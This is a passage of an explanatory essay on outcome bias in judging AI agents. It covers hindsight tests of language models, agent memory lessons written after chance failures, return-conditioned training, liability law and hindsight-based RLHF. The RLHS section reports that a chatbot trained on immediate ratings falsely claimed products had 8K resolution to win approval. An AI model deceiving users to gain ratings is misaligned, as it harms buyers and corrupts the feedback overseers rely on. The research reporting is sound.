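Hindsight bias would make the second and third estimates higher than the forecast. Jhang planned this test for four model configurations, which used GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. In all four, the estimates made with the instruction were lower than the forecasts. After allowing for sampling error, the average differences were at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang does not identify a cause. The situations come from a public dataset that the models may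 have seen in training, and the wording of the questions also differed.

Dropping the instruction raised the estimates by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 0.9 points for the higher setting of Gemini, so Gemini's estimates stayed below its forecasts even without the instruction. As a possible remedy, Jhang tested asking for five weighted estimates instead of one, which raised Gemini's estimates relative to its forecasts by a further 4.5 points.

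These shifts are smaller than the 11-point effect in people, but the experiments used different questions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The experiments also provide little evidence about rare disasters. In the deployment example, an error of less than half a percentage point is enough to make the better choice look wrong, and an experiment on everyday events can't show whether a model would make an error that small.

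Hindsight may affect models' legal judgements more than their probability estimates. Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated a study of how hindsight affects judgements of legal responsibility, using language models in place of people. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that the effects were much larger in the models than in people. Jhang's models estimated probabilities rather than assigning blame, but they were also newer, so the two studies do not show whether the difference comes from the task or the models.

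### Correcting the wrong decision

People also learn from results, but they may change the wrong thing in response. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle game. Every minute, a player decided how many of five aircraft to send to defend their own carrier and how many to send to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser made recommendations about defence and another about attack. Players saw the final score only after up to seven decisions, so they could not tell from it which decisions had helped.

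Players who had used the riskiest strategy changed it much more often after a bad score than after a good one. They tended to become more cautious after heavy losses, but not reliably after mild ones. Some change after a bad result is sensible, but the players often changed something that mattered little. Scores depended mainly on the timing of defence and were higher when players sent defenders late and a few at a time. The defence adviser recommended sending them immediately and all at once. After a bad game, many players kept the same defence and delayed their attack instead.

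The scores were also a poor guide to how well people had played, because difficulty varied from game to game and the hardest games mostly produced negative scores. A player who changed strategy after a hard game might have been reacting to the difficulty, much as a manager might replace a sound policy after a bad year for the whole industry. The study had only 26 players, too few to estimate precisely how common such mistakes are.

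### Lessons written from chance results

Some AI agents learn in a similar way. After each run, the agent writes a short lesson in a memory file and reads it before later runs. If a sound decision fails by chance, the agent may write a lesson against repeating it. Nakayashiki tested this in 256 invented settings, where the agent had a recurring task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and a choice of two tools. In a log of their last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool had succeeded 80 to 93 percent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 percent. With records this long and a gap this wide, no single new result could change which tool had the better record.

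A scripted previous run used one of the tools and either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. A language model then wrote a lesson from that run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and chose which tool to call first in the next run. The memory item was either the lesson, an irrelevant fact about the task, or a lesson from a run with the opposite result.

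Nakayashiki fixed the protocol in advance and collected 90,084 answers from 11 models. After the better tool failed by chance, models that had read a lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of runs. Models that had read an irrelevant note or a lesson from a success did so in 0.4 percent. The lesson contained no new observations about the tools, because every session included the same log and information about the failure.

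The lesson had this effect only when it came with the report of a failure. When models read the same lesson after a success, they chose the worse tool in 0.2 percent of runs. If the better tool fails one time in eight, and the lesson matters only in the run after a failure, lessons would cause a wrong choice in about 1.4 percent of all runs. An agent that accumulates many such lessons could do better or worse.

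Lucky successes did much less damage. After the worse tool succeeded, models that had read the lesson chose it again in 0.4 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for those that had read an irrelevant note. ReasoningBank's instructions may explain part of the difference. After a failure, the model must work out why the run failed and how to prevent this, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. After a lucky success, the log still shows that the tool is unreliable. In the scripts, the agent also gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

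The average conceals large differences between models. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one, including with two remedies that Nakayashiki tested:

| Model | Lesson from the failure | Lesson with a reminder | Lesson from neutral instructions | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
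| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Each model read only lessons it had written itself, so these figures don't show whether the models that did badly wrote worse lessons or read them less carefully. The examples suggest both may happen. After a backup tool failed, Qwen wrote that an agent should immediately try the other tool *in the same run*. The advice was reasonable, but in the next session Qwen applied it to the first choice of a new run. Opus, in contrast, described one failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended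 keeping the more reliable tool.

Searching the lessons for suspicious advice wouldn't reliably find the harmful ones. Opus named the worse tool in 67 percent of its lessons from these failures but never chose it afterwards. Grok never named the worse tool in its lessons but chose it in 10.5 percent of runs. Testing whether a model obeys planted instructions wouldn't be enough either. When the memory item ordered the model to use the worse tool, Kimi never obeyed and Grok almost never did, yet both followed their own misleading lessons.

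In half of the settings, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson raised the rate of wrong choices by about 4 percentage points in those settings and by 18 points in the others. Choosing the worse tool is clearly a mistake only if failures are independent. Otherwise, the cause of the last failure might still be present, which would be a reason to switch. But models with an irrelevant note had the same reason and almost never switched. Because the two halves used different settings, the comparison does not prove that the statement caused the whole difference.

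One remedy was a three-sentence reminder to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a change only if it was not. In effect, this asked the model to use decision-time regret. The reminder reduced the average rate of wrong choices from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. The other remedy used the same neutral instructions after successes and failures, and told the model to say if nothing needed to change. It reduced the rate to 3.1 percent. Neither remedy clearly helped Mistral, and the reminder had no clear effect on Qwen or Kimi. Because the neutral instructions changed two things at once, it is unclear which one helped.

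The remedies might also stop an agent from learning things it should. Every failure in the study was temporary, so the right lesson was always to change nothing. A model that always wrote "nothing needs to change" would have scored perfectly, but it would keep using a permanently broken tool.

Nakayashiki also notes that the study doesn't separate the effect of the lesson's advice from the effect of mentioning the failure a second time. Testing a memory item that recorded the failure without advice would help distinguish them. Each model wrote one lesson per case and read it once, and nobody has repeated the study. Language models did most of the work on the study, including its reviews, although a separate reimplementation of the main analysis gave the same results.

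### Training that copies luck

Lessons in a memory file are easy to inspect and delete. If a developer instead trains a model on successful runs, the effects of luck become part of the model's weights.

In *return-conditioned training*, a model learns from logged runs to predict each action from the situation and the run's eventual return. The developer then asks for a high return, and the model imitates the actions that went with high returns in the log. This works well when chance plays no part. In a maze with fixed walls, for example, a run that reached the exit quickly must have taken a good route.

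When chance matters, the model can learn to make terrible choices. Suppose an agent can take a sure 5 or a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.1 and −20 otherwise. The gamble has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17. A log of 10,000 runs might look like this:

| Action | Return | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 5 | 9,000 |
| Gamble | 10 | 100 |
| Gamble | −20 | 900 |

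If the developer asks for a return of 10, the model always gambles, because every run that returned 10 was a gamble. It has a decision-time regret of 22 each time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it imitates action a when asked for return r is

P(a | r) = P(r | a) × P(a) / P(r)

The formula includes the chance that the action produces the requested return, but not what happens when it doesn't. The model would choose the gamble just as often whether it could lose 20 or 20 million. A larger log would not help, because the model has learned the pattern in the data correctly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the penalties for failed gambles lower the average reward and would eventually discourage gambling.

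Training only on the best runs has the same flaw, and with this log a stricter selection makes the model worse. The top 10 percent of the log contains 100 winning gambles and 900 sure options, so a model that imitated it would gamble a tenth of the time. The top 1 percent consists entirely of winning gambles, so a model that imitated it would always gamble.

Asking for a lower return does not solve the problem in general. Asking for 5 produces the right choice in this example, but in the deployment example it produces a slow deployment, which is the worse choice at the usual odds. Asking for 10 produces a fast deployment whether the chance of an outage is one in 1,000 or one in 50, even though the slow route is better at one in 50. A developer who knew which return to ask for would already know which route was better.

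Paster, McIlraith and Ba describe this failure in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). They correct it by sorting the runs into groups, so that a run's group gives no information about its luck, and replacing each run's return with its group's average. In the example, the gambles form one group, averaging −17, and the sure options form another, averaging 5. A model asked for the best average, 5, then takes the sure option. As in the earlier account of a finished run, a high return can come from few errors or from good luck, and averaging removes the effect of luck.

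The sorting is harder when an agent makes several decisions. Suppose its policy is to deploy a change and roll it back if errors appear. All runs under this policy belong in one group. Sorting them by whether the agent rolled the change back would separate the unlucky runs from the lucky ones, and the model would learn to imitate the lucky group because it would have the higher average.

Averaging also can't account for disasters that are missing from the log. In the earlier example of an outage that costs 10,000, more than a third of logs with 1,000 fast deployments would contain no outage. In such a log, the average return for deploying fast is 10, so the corrected method would still train the model to take the risk.

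## When later outcomes should count

A judge could avoid outcome bias by not learning how a decision turned out, but would lose useful information. The outcome can be evidence of what the agent knew, and it can help a judge whom the agent misled to correct the mistake. Counting outcomes can also give companies a reason to take care.

### Evidence of what the agent knew

Baron and Hershey accepted that a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision when the decision-maker knows things the judge does not, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to lie about them.

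Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be careful, with failures in 1 percent of runs, or careless, with failures in 5 percent. If a run fails, the probability that the system is careful becomes

P(careful | failure) = (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.17

A success raises the probability only from 50 to 51 percent, because both kinds of system nearly always succeed. It takes about 39 successes to cancel out one failure.

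Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, returned to the question of when such reasoning is justified. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply with the same title, reports their view that research had not shown judging by outcomes to be a bias. He objected that their argument was a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that because careless systems fail and this system failed, this system is careless. The probabilistic version is sound, however, if the judge also considers how often careful systems fail, as the calculation above does.

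Courts have disagreed about evidence that comes to light only after a decision. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) discusses *Sherrod v. Berry*, an American case in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. The officer described a quick movement, as if for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this, and a search found no weapon. Most of the appeal judges thought the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it. The dissenters replied that this fact could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. By Wittlin's test, an outcome is relevant if it is more likely under one side's account of the facts than under the other's. An unarmed man is presumably less likely to move as if he were drawing a gun, which supports the dissenters' view.

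The argument no longer applies once the judge knows the facts. Wittlin imagines a father who takes half of the money he manages for his children to a casino and bets it all on black at roulette, with a 52.6 percent chance of losing it. Whether he wins or loses, a judge learns nothing from the result about whether the bet was prudent, because everybody already knows the odds. The same is true of an AI agent's decision if a log contains everything the agent knew and the judge can assess that information.

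If the review is imperfect, the outcome is still some evidence of whether the system was careful. Suppose a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome reads the log and classifies each kind of system correctly 95 percent of the time. A system that passes the review has a 95 percent chance of being careful, and a failure lowers this to 79 percent. With a reviewer who is right 99.9 percent of the time, a failure would lower it only from 99.9 to 99.5 percent. The log also has to be trustworthy. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) points out that the people judging an agent can often get detailed information only with the agent's cooperation.

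A judge must also avoid counting the same outcome twice. Every negligence case involves an injury, and Wittlin argues that jurors should start from the general rate of negligence and then adjust it for the injury. Others, including the American judge Richard Posner, would start every case at even odds. Suppose one AI system in ten is careless, and a failure raises the probability of carelessness from 10 to 36 percent. An investigator who already knows that 36 percent of the systems in past failure investigations were careless should not adjust that figure for the failure, because it already takes the failure into account. Adjusting again would raise the probability to 74 percent.

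### A reason to take care

Outcomes can also matter when the aim is to influence future decisions. Suppose an outage would cost a company's customers 1,000, and the company can choose among three levels of care:

| Precaution | Cost of care | Chance of an outage | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 20 | 20 |
| Automatic tests | 5 | 0.5% | 5 | 10 |
| Tests and manual review | 7 | 0.4% | 4 | 11 |

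Automatic tests have the lowest total cost, but a company that never has to pay for outages will save the 5 and skip them.

Under *strict liability*, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Its expected penalty equals the expected harm, which is the probability of an outage multiplied by the loss, so the company bears the total cost in the table and chooses the tests. A single penalty depends heavily on luck, but the company has to choose before it knows the outcome, so it bases its choice on the average penalty. Charging for outcomes can therefore lead the company to the choice with no decision-time regret, even though it will sometimes pay 1,000 afterwards.

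Under a *negligence* rule, the company pays only if it took less than reasonable care. The Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, who stated it in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, is one way to define this. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. The tests cost 5 and reduce expected harm by 15, so skipping them is negligent. Manual review costs another 2 but reduces expected harm by only 1, so skipping it is reasonable. A company that runs the tests therefore pays 5 and owes no damages, while a company that skips them can expect to pay 20.

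The Hand formula judges a decision by what could have been known at the time, because P is the probability of harm that a reasonable person could have estimated beforehand, including through any investigation worth making. In an earlier case that Wittlin cites, Hand wrote that judges think of the duty of care "as though it were imposed before the event".

The next table gives the company's expected costs under both rules, and under two conditions in which they go wrong:

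| Precaution | Strict liability | Negligence, correct standard | Negligence, standard too high | Strict liability, company can pay only 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Automatic tests | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Tests and manual review | 11 | 7 | 7 | 7.8 |
| Company's choice | Tests | Tests | Tests and review | None |

A court applying the negligence rule has to estimate, after the accident, how large the risk was beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment suggests people do this badly. If the court thinks manual review would have reduced expected harm by 3 when the true figure was 1, it will treat skipping the review as negligent. The company will then pay for the review to avoid liability, spending 2 to prevent an expected harm of 1. Under strict liability, the court needs to measure only the harm that occurred. Outcomes can therefore be a better basis for penalties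 when nobody can reliably reconstruct the decision.

Strict liability can also discourage changes that aren't worth making. Suppose a change is worth 8 to the company but costs 10 in total, even with the tests. Under strict liability the company bears the full 10, so it won't make the change. Under the negligence rule it pays only the 5 for the tests, so it will make the change unless the court also asks whether the change was worth making at all.

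The last column shows the main weakness of strict liability. A company that can pay only 200 treats every larger loss as a loss of 200, so it expects to pay 4 without the tests and 6 with them. It would run the tests only if it could pay more than about 333. The negligence rule works slightly better, with a threshold of 250, because a company that takes reasonable care is not liable at all.

Developers can create the same problem in training by capping penalties. In the original deployment example, if the chance of an outage is 1 percent and the developer caps the penalty at 200, fast deployment has an average reward of 7.9, although its true value is −0.1. The agent will learn to prefer it to the slow route, which is worth 5.

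When a company could not pay for a disaster caused by its AI system, a regulator can examine the system in advance. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) gives the example of a regulator who wants to limit risky lending. Defaults depend on the lender's algorithm, but also on who applies and on the state of the economy, so judging the lender only by defaults may punish it for bad luck. Unlike a loan officer's discretion, a trained algorithm exists in full before anyone uses it, so the regulator can test it before it does any harm.

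Such tests may cost more than counting defaults. Gillis and colleagues also describe a cheaper option, in which the regulator sets a standard for the algorithm but checks compliance only after something goes wrong. The outcome then determines which systems to examine, not the verdict. If one system in ten is careless, as in the earlier example, random checks find a careless one 10 percent of the time, and checks after a failure find one 36 percent of the time. But a check after a disaster comes too late to prevent it, and the threat of a check does little to deter a company that could not pay anyway.

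### Software under the revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, mixes strict liability with a limited excuse based on what people could have known. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (Many summaries say after 9 December, but a correction published in May 2026 gives the earlier date.)

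Injured people must prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them. As Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains, they do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. Software now counts as a product, unless it is free and open-source and was developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), cloud services are included, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

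Under the European Union's product liability directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm only if its product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts assess whether a system is defective, they must consider the effects of anything it learns after its release. A later, better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective. The directive covers only certain losses of individuals, such as injuries and damage to private property or data, so an online shop could not use it to recover sales lost in an outage.

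A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is no excuse. In the earlier example of overwritten customer orders, a developer who had failed to read the warning in the database manual could not use this defence. It would probably be available, though, for a fault that nobody could have described at the time.

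For software, the relevant time may extend well beyond the release. The defence also refers to the period in which the product is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps that control while it can still supply updates, so it may lose the defence if the fault becomes discoverable during that time. It also cannot use the separate defence that the defect arose only after the release if the cause was software within its control or a missing safety update.

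Any member state may depart from the defence for undiscoverable defects and hold manufacturers liable for those too. A new or amended national rule must be specific, justified and proportionate, and the state must notify the European Commission and wait before applying it. National laws were still incomplete as the deadline approached. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its law, while ten other states had published drafts. *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the Irish law firm Matheson, reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December.

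Under the European Union's rules, a court can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. It must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, so a company with good records is better able to defend itself. If the liable companies are insolvent, member states may compensate injured people through special schemes. These schemes help the injured but do not restore the companies' incentive to take care.

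National law still mostly governs claims outside the directive, including ordinary negligence claims. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in late 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 about bringing software and AI systems under strict product liability.

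### Raters who see what happened

Hindsight can also help a judge whom the agent has misled. Developers often train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which raters compare answers and the chatbot learns to give the kind they prefer. Raters usually rate answers right after the conversation, before anyone has acted on the advice, so they have to predict how useful it will be. The chatbot's answer influences that prediction, so the chatbot can get better ratings by making people too optimistic.

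*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with chatbots that advise shoppers. In one case, a customer wanted a product with 8K resolution, which none of the three options had. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed two did.

Their alternative, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, shows raters the likely consequences before they give a verdict. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what, if anything, to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as whether the product meets the customer's needs. The developer can leave the conversation out of the simulator's instructions so that the chatbot's claims can't influence the simulated result. During training, the language model Llama-3.1-70B acted as both rater and simulator.

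The researchers scored each purchase by its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. Both rose when the training used ratings given with hindsight.

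They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who each used one of the two versions:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product, not on how far the purchase fell short of the best option. As the first row shows, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought, so immediate ratings are a poor basis for training.

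This use of hindsight is compatible with judging the chatbot by the information it had at the time. The chatbot had the full list of product features, which the customers could not see. When customers later learned that a product lacked 8K resolution, they learned something the chatbot already had access to when it answered.

Hindsight is less reliable when the outcome depends on something the chatbot could not have known. Suppose the chatbot recommends a product and correctly warns that one in ten breaks within a year. If the simulated product breaks, the rater may give good advice a low rating. Averaging over many simulations would remove the effect of luck if the simulator has the right odds and the ratings reflect how good or bad each result is.

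The second condition is hard to meet if raters only choose the better of two conversations, as they did in this study. Such choices have the same flaw as counting how often each drug in Jackson's case proved best. When the chance of an outage is 1 percent, an adviser who recommends deploying fast would win 99 of 100 comparisons with one who recommends deploying slowly, even though deploying fast is worth 5.1 less on average. The problem was smaller in the shopping study, where no purchase could score below −1, but it could be serious for advice that occasionally leads to disaster.

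The simulator may also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors give the chatbot no incentive to mislead people, because the chatbot's answers don't affect those errors. But if the simulator leaves out a disaster, the raters won't see it and may reward the advice that causes it. The researchers also acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss consequences that develop over many stages.
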